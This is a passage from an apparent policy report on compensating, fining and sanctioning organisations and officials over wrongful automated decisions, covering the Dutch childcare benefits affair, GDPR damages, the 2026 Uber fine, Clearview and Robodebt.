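Authorities took into care about 2,000 children of victims of the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Statistics Netherlands found that victims' families were no more likely to have a child removed than comparable families. This suggests that the affair was not a major cause of removals, but debt may still have been the deciding factor in particular families. Ministers have promised separate measures for these young people and acknowledged the effect of repeated state intervention, which began with the wrongful repayment demands (1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026)).

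Some children have sued for more. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the District Court of The Hague found the state liable to the children of one victim, in a ruling published on 25 November 2026. The tax authority had reclaimed large sums from their mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding her other benefits. The state had already accepted liability to her, but argued that this gave the children no claim and that they had received their payment under the children's scheme.

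The judges agreed that liability to a parent does not automatically extend to her children, because the rules on childcare benefit protect the person who applies for it. But they held that the state had a separate duty of care to these children. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires the state to consider the interests of any child its decisions affect. The children depended on the family's income, and officials could have foreseen that eight years of mounting demands would leave the family in serious financial distress.

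The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not make the state liable to all children of victims. It has not yet decided how much the children lost, and it urged the two sides to settle. Calculating the loss will be difficult because nobody knows what job a child would have had if she had grown up without the debts. Members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

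### Paying people who may not have been harmed

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the scheme had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The figure came from seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC, which also saw internal emails and memos, reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings, and that this had delayed help for genuine victims.

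The dispute is mainly about letters in which the tax authority asked parents for documents. If a parent did not answer, the authority used to stop her benefit. Many parents later told the scheme that they had never received such a letter. In 2020 officials believed that the authority's records of its letters were incomplete, as they had been in some earlier investigations. Ministers, with broad support in parliament, decided that the parent's account should prevail. If the agency couldn't find a letter, it generally recognised the parent as a victim.

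In the summer of 2024 the agency received a specific tip about a database of letters sent and replies received. The government's auditors examined the database and reported in February 2026. By the end of June the state had used the database in eight civil lawsuits. In each case, the state had compensated a parent because a request was missing, then found the request in the database.

In one of these cases, a family had received €718,250 in total, including €430,250 for the mother and more than €260,000 for the father. Their children sued for more. In June 2026 the District Court of Midden-Nederland held that the children had not shown which decisions were unlawful or why. The ruling could still be appealed.

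Palmen called NRC's account "incorrect and incomplete". She pointed out that the database shows only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded. A parent may also qualify for several reasons at once. She said the government could find the true number only by assessing everyone again, which would distress families and delay the scheme. Nobody will have to return any money. The agency now checks the database for new applications, objections and lawsuits.

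Her first point is good. A parent who received a letter may have sent in her papers and had them ignored, or lost a whole year's benefit over a small gap. The eight lawsuits don't show how common mistakes are either, because few parents sue and those who do may be unusual. But NRC's seven sources knew the files well, and the ministry has offered no estimate of its own. Reassessing a random sample of a few hundred of the 43,753 parents would be enough to make one. The agency could promise in advance that nobody in the sample would lose anything, so that parents need not fear being reassessed.

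### How strict the test should be

If NRC's figure is right, the scheme paid at least €600 million (20,000 × €30,000) to people it should have refused, and fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims. The total cost would be higher, because recognised parents can also receive debt relief, compensation for further damage and payments for relatives.

A stricter test would have avoided much of this but excluded more genuine victims. Suppose 70,000 people apply, 24,000 of whom suffered harm, and each successful applicant gets €30,000. The accuracy figures for the two tests are invented.

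| | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed people who are paid | 23,500 | 19,000 |
| Harmed people who are refused | 500 | 5,000 |
| Unharmed people who are paid | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Total payments | €1,305 million | €630 million |

The loose test compensates 4,500 more harmed people, but also 18,000 more people who were not harmed. Paying those 18,000 people costs €540 million, or €120,000 for each additional harmed person compensated. A government might accept that cost rather than turn away families the state has already ruined. But the €540 million could instead give each of the 23,500 harmed people another €23,000.

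A strict test also takes longer to apply. If caseworkers can finish 2,000 files a month with the loose test, they need 35 months for all 70,000. At 1,000 a month with the strict test, they need 70 months. However, the loose test sends many more people on to the next stage, where they can claim for further damage. In the Netherlands about 60% of recognised parents are likely to do so. At 1,000 claims a month, clearing them would take about 26 months after the loose test but less than 13 after the strict one. The extra delay from the loose test falls on the people with the largest losses, which fits NRC's report that genuine victims had to wait longer.

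A lenient scheme may also attract more applicants. In the Netherlands, the number of applicants rose from 31,325 in April 2021 to 68,376 at the end of 2023. Some of the new applicants were surely genuine victims who had just heard about the scheme or found the courage to apply, so the increase doesn't show how many people applied just for the money.

The best design would apply a loose test to a modest first payment and a stricter test to larger ones. A parent could keep her €30,000 based on her own account, but the agency would check its records before paying €400,000. The Dutch scheme instead let one lenient decision qualify a whole family for almost everything else it offered. Palmen is now considering whether the database of letters can limit this, but thousands of families have already settled.

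### Damages under Article 82 of the GDPR

Most victims of a wrong decision have no government compensation scheme to turn to. In the EU, people can claim damages under Article 82 of the GDPR if they show that an organisation broke data protection law and that the breach caused them financial or emotional harm. The organisation can escape liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

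In the leading case, Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people might favour. A man who learned that it had linked him to a party he did not support said he felt exposed and upset, and asked for €1,000. In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. It has since held that damages under Article 82 are meant to compensate people, not to punish the organisation, and that an apology can be enough in some cases.

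Awards for distress alone tend to be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a Facebook user who had lost control of some personal data in a leak. Few people would sue individually for €100, but 100,000 users suing together could claim €10 million.

Someone refused a loan may lose more money. If an unlawful credit score forces a customer to borrow €10,000 at 9% interest instead of 5%, she pays roughly €400 more in the first year. To recover that money, she has to show that a lawful assessment would have got her the cheaper loan, and the lender holds most of the evidence.

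Article 82 would not have solved the main problem in the Dutch scandal, because an agency can apply a harsh repayment rule to accurate data without breaking data protection law. The use of nationality in the risk model was a clear breach. But a parent who sued over it would have had to show that the model flagged her partly because of her nationality and that the resulting check caused her losses.

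### The SafeRent settlement

In the United States, tenants used housing discrimination law to win compensation from SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. Her landlord of 17 years confirmed she paid her rent on time, and she had a housing voucher, a government subsidy that covers part of a poor tenant's rent. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent score and told her it did not accept appeals. She ended up in a flat that cost US$200 a month more.

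Louis and another applicant sued in 2022. They alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied too much on credit history and ignored the value of a voucher. SafeRent replied that landlords, not SafeRent, decided whom to accept. A judge still let the discrimination claims go ahead in 2023, a year before Derek Mobley won a similar argument against Workday.

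SafeRent settled for about US$2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score. This applies across the country, so it helps many people outside the lawsuit. But landlords can still see applicants' credit histories, and some will reject applicants because of them even without a score.

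## Setting a fine that changes behaviour

Refunds and compensation go to the people a company has harmed, while a fine normally goes to the state and is mainly meant to deter that company and others from breaking the law.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break the law if it expects to gain more than it loses, so a fine deters it only if:

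chance of a fine × size of the fine > gain from the breach

Suppose a lender gains €10 million by letting software refuse customers instead of paying staff to check the refusals, and has a 5% chance of being fined. To outweigh the gain on average, the fine has to exceed €10 million ÷ 0.05 = €200 million. But if the lender has a turnover of €2 billion and the law limits fines to 4% of turnover, the regulator can fine it at most €80 million. The expected fine is then 5% of €80 million, or €4 million, which is less than the €10 million the lender gains.

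A regulator can catch more companies even though it can't raise the legal ceiling on fines. If it doubles the chance of a fine to 10%, the necessary fine falls to €100 million. Once the chance exceeds 12.5%, €80 million is enough. Funding random inspections may therefore deter more breaches than raising the ceiling.

The model leaves out several factors, and they don't all change the required fine in the same direction. Lawyers, compensation and lost business also cost a company money, so the fine doesn't have to be the only deterrent. In the example, these other losses would have to exceed €120 million to make up for the ceiling. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford et al., 2021) found that companies' share prices fell by about 1% on average in the days after a fine, which usually cost shareholders far more than the fine did. But share prices move for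 many reasons, and a fall over a few days may not last.

Damage to a company's reputation probably deters wrong automated decisions less than it deters most other wrongdoing, because the people harmed are often not the company's customers. A job applicant rejected by a screening program can't take her business elsewhere, because the employer pays for the program.

Delay weakens a fine. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, a €200 million fine six years from now costs it only about €126 million in today's terms. By then, the managers who approved the breach may also have left and kept their bonuses.

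The model also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the law. Many faulty systems result from honest mistakes, and a company can't weigh the likely fine for a breach it hasn't noticed. Heavy fines can still encourage it to test its software, but they can also punish conduct that was hard to avoid. Uber received an earlier fine for sending drivers' data to the United States. A court had struck down the legal basis for such transfers in 2020, and governments took three years to replace it. After the fine, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, complained that regulators had given companies no useful guidance during those years (Fortune, 2024). That objection is fair when the law really was unclear, but much weaker when a company never checked what the law required.

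### How European authorities calculate a fine

The GDPR caps fines for some breaches at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for others at €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher (Hunton Privacy Blog, *EDPB publishes guidelines on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR*, 2022). The 4% cap applies to breaches of Article 22.

The ceilings leave a huge range, so the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities has agreed a common method. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out five steps:

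1. Identify what the company did, and whether it amounts to one breach or several.
2. Choose a starting amount, based on the type of breach, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
3. Raise or lower the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check that the result is within the legal maximum.
5. Ask whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

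In the second step, the authority sets a starting amount based on how serious the breach is. This is 0–10% of the maximum for low seriousness, 10–20% for medium and 20–100% for high. To judge seriousness, the authority considers how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected or could have affected, how badly it harmed them, and whether the company acted deliberately. It can give extra weight to an imbalance of power, such as the one between an employer and its staff.

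For the lender in the example, the maximum fine is €80 million, so the starting amount for a highly serious breach would be between €16 million and €80 million. Suppose the authority chooses €24 million and adds a quarter because the lender has broken the same rule before. The fine is then €30 million, well below the maximum. But if the lender gained €10 million from the breach, a €30 million fine deters it only if the chance of being fined is more than one in three. The method never requires the authority to divide the gain by the chance of a fine, so a fine can follow every step and still leave the breach profitable.

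Small companies get large reductions. A recruitment firm with a turnover of €8 million faces a maximum fine of €20 million, and the starting amount for a highly serious breach would be between €4 million and that maximum, which could bankrupt it. The guidelines therefore let the authority reduce the starting amount for companies of this size to between 0.3% and 2% of its original value, which gives a range of €12,000 to €400,000. Companies with a turnover above €500 million get no such reduction.

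In the third step, the authority does not reduce the fine for ordinary cooperation with the investigation or for a clean record, since obeying the law is the norm. But it may reduce the fine if the company reported the breach before anyone else did, or acted quickly to limit the harm.

Such a reduction has to be large to change a company's decision. Suppose a company discovers that its software has been breaking the law, and estimates that it has a 5% chance of an €80 million fine if it stays silent, which is an expected loss of €4 million. If reporting the error would lead to a certain fine of €20 million, the company can expect to save money by hiding the error, even though the fine for reporting is 75% lower. A regulator that wants companies to report their own errors should promise them a very small fine, or none, provided that they also put things right for the people affected.

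The guidelines don't require authorities to publish the exact starting amount or how much each circumstance changed it. This makes it harder for companies to treat fines as a price list, but it also makes a large fine hard for outsiders to check.

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act adds three ceilings. The table applies these and the GDPR's ceilings to the same lender. The last column shows how likely a fine at the ceiling must be to deter a violation that gains the lender €10 million.

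| Breach | Ceiling (whichever is higher) | At €2 billion turnover | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, mainly duties such as security and record-keeping | €10 million or 2% | €40 million | Over 25% |
| GDPR, basic principles and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €80 million | Over 12.5% |
| AI Act, misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | Over 50% |
| AI Act, duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | Over 17% |
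| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | Over 7% |

Most hiring, credit and benefits systems are high-risk rather than banned, so they fall under the 3% ceiling instead of the 7% ceiling for banned practices. This makes the maximum fine for mishandling such a system lower under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The low ceiling for misleading an authority is also a weakness, because a provider facing a €60 million fine for a faulty system could save money by giving false answers about it, unless the authority can punish both.

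For small companies and start-ups, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000 for breaching its duties on high-risk systems. This protects small firms from ruinous fines, but a small vendor can sell software that rejects millions of applicants.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for cutting drivers off from its app without any human involvement, by far the largest fine imposed on a company for automated decisions about people.

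Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week. According to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, he asked Uber for the data it held about him because he couldn't understand why other drivers earned more, and Uber refused or sent only part of it. In 2019, after he helped organise protests across France, Uber disconnected him without explanation. He suspected an algorithm had made the decision.

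A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took up the case for 171 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, received their complaint in 2020 and more material in 2021, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. It permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the authority also found Uber did not tell drivers enough about these decisions.

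Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Some drivers do cheat in these ways, but a driver may also take a detour because a road is closed, which a human reviewer could have learned by asking the driver.

Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine, 4% of turnover, was about €1.78 billion. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the actual fine at about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. The authority probably classed the breach as highly serious, because otherwise it would have started at no more than 20% of the maximum, or about €356 million, and had to more than double that amount in the later steps.

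Uber calls the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that drivers can dispute its decisions. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. But in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), PersonalData.IO, the Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, says its research found that deactivations were automated, with no warning and no opportunity to appeal.

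The figure of 126 drivers covers one year of a case that spans five, and leaves out everyone whom Uber suspended temporarily. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which does sound absurd, but this overstates the amount because 126 is not the total. Suspensions may well have been the larger problem, since a driver with a car loan can get into trouble after two weeks without income, even if Uber then restores the account. The guidelines also let an authority count people who could have been affected, and every Uber driver in Europe worked under the same rules. Publishing its own count of affected drivers would have been the obvious way for the authority to answer Uber's argument, but it has not done so.

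Uber's better argument is that it gained too little from the breach to justify so large a fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that Uber suspended a million drivers over the five years and that a proper review of each case would have cost €7.50. Skipping the reviews would have saved €7.5 million. Even with a 1% chance of being caught, a fine of €825 million would be enough to deter that, because the expected fine would be €8.25 million. The true savings are unknown, and automatic suspensions may also have prevented losses from fraud. But if the savings were close to €7.5 million, a much smaller fine would have deterred Uber at any realistic chance of detection. A court could reasonably uphold the finding and reduce the fine.

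Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. Dutch law suspends data protection fines while a challenge is pending, so Uber doesn't have to pay yet. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn large European fines on technology companies after years of appeals. Uber is still contesting the €290 million fine it received in 2024 over data transfers, which arose from the same drivers' complaints.

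### The years between breach and fine

A driver whom Uber's software cut off in 2018 waited eight years for the authority's decision. The delay came partly from passing the case between countries and consulting other regulators, and partly from the size of the case. The Dutch investigation into the data transfers began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and that part of the complaint took more than three years to produce a fine.

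In this case the delay may have made the fine larger. The ceiling depends on turnover in the year before the decision, not the year of the breach, and Uber grew quickly. It reported revenue of about US$32 billion (roughly €30 billion) for 2022, and the same 1.85% of that would have been about €560 million. For a company in decline, delay makes the fine smaller, and a company that has gone bankrupt may pay nothing.

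Uber had stopped the practice before it was fined. Just Auto reports Uber's statement that it discontinued the policies years ago, and the authority agrees that the breaches have ended. Uber may have stopped because of the investigation or drivers' lawsuits in the Netherlands, or it might have stopped anyway. The fine can therefore only affect what Uber and other companies do next.

### What the drivers receive

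The drivers receive nothing from the €825 million, which will go to the Dutch state if Uber loses its appeal. To get money, they have to show under Article 82 of the GDPR that the breach caused them a loss. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation.

In a separate case in Amsterdam, Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, including the UK (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). It alleges that Uber's pay system has cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The case concerns how Uber sets pay and allocates work, so winning it would not compensate anyone for losing an account.

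Paying each of the 171 complainants €10,000 would cost €1.71 million, about 0.2% of the fine. An authority can't normally award damages, but it can reduce a fine when a company limits the harm to the people affected. It could tell a company early in the investigation that a prompt and generous compensation scheme would earn a large reduction. The state would receive less money, but the drivers would not have to start a new lawsuit seven or eight years after losing their income.

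### Smaller settlements and unpaid fines

American cases have produced much smaller sums, but the people harmed have sometimes received more. iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this when she applied twice with different dates of birth and was offered an interview only for the application with the later date. The software applied a fixed age limit and used no machine learning, although many reports called the case America's first settlement over AI in hiring.

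The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. In August 2023 the companies settled for US$365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. This was less than 0.05% of Uber's fine, but the money went to the applicants, who received at most about US$1,800 each on average.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts US$2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending models for unfair results. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A separate rule automatically refused people because of their immigration status. Earnest denied breaking the law, but agreed to test its models, keep records of them and report to the attorney general. These duties will probably protect future applicants better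 than the payment, because they make a repeat of the error easier to detect.

| Case | Amount | Who gets the money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Netherlands, 2026 | €824.99 million | The Dutch state | Under appeal |
| iTutorGroup, United States, 2023 | US$365,000 | Rejected applicants | Settled |
| Earnest, Massachusetts, 2025 | US$2.5 million | The state | Settled |
| Clearview AI, four EU countries, 2022–2024 | About €96 million | The states that fined it | Unpaid |

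Clearview AI, the American face-search company, shows how little a fine can do to a company beyond a regulator's reach. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says EU law doesn't apply to it.

Deterrence depends on the chance that a company will actually pay the fine. If that chance is zero, a €30 million fine deters no more than a €30 one. The AI Act now bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, but a higher maximum won't help an authority that can't collect the fines it issues.

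Authorities have better options against such a company. They can pursue its customers inside the EU, as Sweden did in 2021 when it fined its police for using Clearview. They can also pursue the people who run it. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and in 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Directors who want to travel to Europe have more reason to worry about a criminal case than about a fine their company can ignore.

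### Whether fines work

Very few complaints lead to a fine. In January 2025 noyb, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, calculated from official statistics that Europe's data protection authorities had imposed a fine in only about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023. Many complaints don't need a fine, because they are trivial, mistaken or easy to resolve without one.

The figure also overstates the average chance that a company which breaks the law will be fined, because most people never complain. If one breach in ten led to a complaint and 1.3% of complaints led to a fine, the overall chance would be 0.13%. To deter a gain of €10 million, the fine would have to exceed €7.7 billion. Large companies attract more attention, so Uber's chance of a fine was surely higher than a local letting agency's. But for most companies, no lawful fine could be large enough to make up for such a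 low chance of receiving one.

The best evidence that fines can work comes from pollution regulation. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied large American pulp and paper mills that discharged waste into rivers. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this drop came from other mills, whose managers had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other steps without a fine had no detectable effect.

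This is an impressive result for a fairly small intervention, but American mills must regularly measure and report what they discharge. A regulator can see most violations on paper, so each fine is a credible threat to other mills. Companies don't have to report their wrong refusals every month. When one lender is fined, other lenders learn that the regulator is willing to punish, but not that it is likely to catch them.

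Small fines can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, ran an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about US$3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose and settled at roughly twice the earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late.

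The likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for a service. Companies differ from parents in many ways, and a large enough fine would surely have worked in Haifa too. But a fine can also weaken the objections of a company's compliance staff. If the maximum penalty for hiding a bad audit is US$547,500 a year, as it is for one continuing violation of New York City's hiring law, a manager can budget for it. Compliance staff who warn about the fine then have a weaker argument than if they said that hiding the audit was illegal.

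There is little direct evidence on how fines change automated decisions. Even the Dutch authority's repeated fines against Uber provide little. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, lists fines of €600,000 in 2018, €10 million in early 2024 and €290 million later that year. The two larger fines could not have prevented the automatic deactivations, which had already ended. The sequence shows only that €600,000 was not enough to make Uber careful about every part of data protection law.

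A regulator can learn more by checking conduct than by counting fines. It could test a random sample of companies in the same industry before announcing a large fine, and another sample a year later. If the share breaking the rule hasn't fallen, the fine has not worked as a general deterrent. Other bad signs are repeated fines for the same breach, a growing gap between the sums a regulator announces and the sums it collects, and companies that set money aside for fines without changing the software.

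### Warnings first, fines later

The main alternative to starting with heavy fines comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator normally begins at the wide base, with advice and persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally the loss of the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

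Ayres and Braithwaite argue that most companies want to obey the law for a mixture of reasons, including pride and a sense of duty. A regulator that treats them all as criminals will make them defensive, and they will put their effort into hiring lawyers and hiding mistakes. Persuasion is also much cheaper, so the regulator can save its resources for the companies that refuse to change. But persuasion only works if everyone believes that the regulator is able and willing to use the penalties at the top of the pyramid. Companies will soon ignore an agency that can only send letters.

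The pollution study counts against this theory, since steps without a fine seemed to achieve nothing. But *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on corporate crime, found that combinations of measures such as inspections, education and penalties reduced offending, while single measures had mixed results. That fits the pyramid fairly well, although the pyramid calls for using measures in sequence, not just in combination.

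More seriously, escalation requires the regulator to deal with the same company repeatedly. Braithwaite had studied coal mines and nursing homes, which inspectors visit regularly. If a regulator has a 5% chance each year of detecting a lender's unlawful software, the lender will use it for 20 years on average before the regulator notices and sends a warning. A company that understands this has no financial reason to obey until the warning arrives. Colorado's new AI law has this weakness because it gives companies 60 days to correct violations.

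Making the first step more expensive helps only a little. If the lender has to return its €10 million gain when caught, a 5% chance of detection costs it an expected €500,000. Escalation therefore suits regulators that inspect often, such as those that supervise banks. A regulator that relies on occasional complaints needs to be willing to fine a firm the first time it catches it, because it may not catch that firm again.

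The regulator's response should depend on what the company did. A company that found its own mistake, reported it and compensated the people affected should usually get advice and a follow-up inspection. A company that cut off people's income without checking whether its software was right should be fined at once, even for a first breach. In cases between these two, the regulator should start with a binding order and a short deadline, and charge the company for every day it fails to comply.

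Regulators should also be quicker to combine corrective orders with fines. The Dutch authority had more options than a warning or an €825 million fine. In 2021 or 2022, it could have tried to order Uber to have a person review every deactivation and reopen the accounts it had closed automatically, while continuing to investigate the fine. The order would have needed solid early evidence and might have faced its own appeal, but it could have put some of the French drivers back to work years before anyone settled how much Uber should pay.

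## Sanctioning public bodies and officials

When a regulator fines a tax authority, the money moves from one public account to another. Taxpayers bear the cost, including the people the authority harmed, whereas Uber's shareholders will bear the cost of its fine if the company loses its appeal. Much of the usual reasoning about deterrence also does not apply, because a public body makes no profit that a fine could outweigh.

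### Fining a public body

Suppose a regulator fines a benefits agency £5 million. If the finance ministry covers the fine, nobody in the agency has much reason to care. If it doesn't, the agency can afford about 100 fewer caseworkers that year, at £50,000 each, and claimants wait longer for their money.

There is still a case for fining public bodies. They may earn no profit, but their ministers and managers often have to deliver savings, which can tempt them in much the same way as profit. When officials proposed Robodebt, the Australian scheme that produced false welfare debts by averaging people's pay, they forecast savings of more than A$1 billion. A fine would have reduced that gain if the government had charged it to the same budget. Managers also have to explain a fine to auditors and parliament. And it is hard to justify fining a private hospital for something a public hospital can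 do without being fined.

The Dutch data protection authority has fined the Dutch tax administration twice. The first fine, in December 2021, was €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality when checking childcare benefits. The second, in April 2022, was €3.7 million for a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom staff had linked to possible fraud, often without good evidence. Together, the fines equal less than 0.1% of the €6.9 billion that the state had spent on the compensation scheme by the end of 2025. The money went to the treasury, which is managed by the finance ministry, the same ministry that is responsible for the tax administration.

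The fines came too late to change much, because the authority had declared the use of nationality unlawful in 2020 and the government had already resigned and started paying parents. The fines mainly showed that the state would apply its own law to itself. The 2020 finding was more useful to parents, who could use it to support their claims.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office decided in June 2022 to fine public bodies only in the worst cases and otherwise to publish reprimands. The commissioner, John Edwards, argued that fining a public service punishes the victims of a data breach twice, because it takes money from services they use. When the office does fine a public body, the fine is much smaller than it would be for a company. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the surnames and roles of all its officers and staff, which put some of them in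 danger from paramilitaries. The office fined it £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this policy.

That case concerned a data leak, and a reprimand may be enough to make a police force protect its spreadsheets. A reprimand is a weaker response to a faulty automated system because it does not oblige anyone to stop using the system. Regulators should normally give a public body a binding order with a deadline, and reserve fines for bodies that ignore the order or hide the fault.

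Article 99(8) of the EU's AI Act lets each member state set its own rules on fining public bodies. The GDPR gives member states a similar choice. Germany used it to exempt most of its public bodies, while the Netherlands did not. If both countries do the same under the AI Act, a Dutch city could be fined for misusing a hiring program, while a German city could not be fined for misusing the same program. For the EU's own institutions, the Act caps fines at €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches, far below the limits for large companies.

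### Sanctions on individuals

A fine on an agency does not hurt any particular person, so people who want someone punished for a scandal usually focus on the officials and ministers responsible.

| Sanction | What someone must show | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline (reprimand, lost pay, demotion) | A breach of the official's duties, on the balance of probabilities | The official has left |
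| Removal from a post | Misconduct, poor performance or, for some senior posts, only lost confidence | The official resigns first |
| Finding of corruption | Dishonesty, bias or a breach of public trust | It carries no penalty of its own |
| Prosecution | A specific crime, usually including intent, beyond reasonable doubt | Missing or unusable evidence |
| Loss of political office | Nothing; it depends on political support | The minister can come back |

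None of these sanctions follows automatically from a wrong decision. Yorke found that staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can be disciplined for failing to comply with its requirements on AI, but points out that such penalties are for breaking a duty, not for an incorrect output. An official who made the required checks and still approved a bad result has usually done nothing punishable.

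Several kinds of immunity also protect individual officials. In the United States, officials sued for violating constitutional rights generally do not have to pay damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time, which is difficult to show when the software is new. Immunity has a sensible purpose, since few people would take a job in child protection or tax enforcement if they could lose their house over one reasonable mistake.

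Immunity from prosecution can also protect a whole institution. In May 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination in the childcare benefits affair. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, because the tax authority is part of the state, which Dutch law protects from prosecution, and they saw no grounds to pursue individual officials. Dutch ministers can be tried for crimes in office only if fellow politicians, in the government or the lower house of parliament, order it.

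Relying on advice often protects officials as an immunity would, although it is not one. A minister who honestly believed a lawyer's assurance that a scheme was lawful has not acted dishonestly, even if the lawyer was wrong. This matters a great deal in large organisations, where almost every decision rests on somebody else's assurance.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

Australia has investigated individual responsibility for an automated system more thoroughly than almost any other country. Its Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 and named people for further investigation in a sealed chapter. It referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission: five senior officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the Cabinet approved Robodebt and later became prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report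 made public* reports that the chapter also recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body and the agency that governs the public service.

The first serious consequence came within days, when the government suspended Kathryn Campbell without pay. She had run the department that paid benefits and by then held a defence job worth about A$900,000 a year. She resigned that month, before the disciplinary inquiry had made any findings.

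That inquiry, by the Australian Public Service Commission, ended in September 2024. It examined 16 people and found that 12 had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. Those still in the service received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. Those who had left received none, because the law allows findings but not sanctions against former officials.

The inquiry publicly named only two people: Campbell, with 12 breaches, and her successor, Renée Leon, with 13. Leon had questioned the scheme's lawfulness in 2018, obtained the government's highest-level legal advice in 2019 and then stopped the averaging. The inquiry found that she had acted too slowly and had misrepresented the legal position to the Ombudsman. She replied that she had moved as fast as she could under a government committed to the scheme, and that she had lost her job soon afterwards.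 Leon's higher count clearly does not make her, the person who ended Robodebt, more to blame than Campbell, who ran it in its first years.

### The corruption investigation

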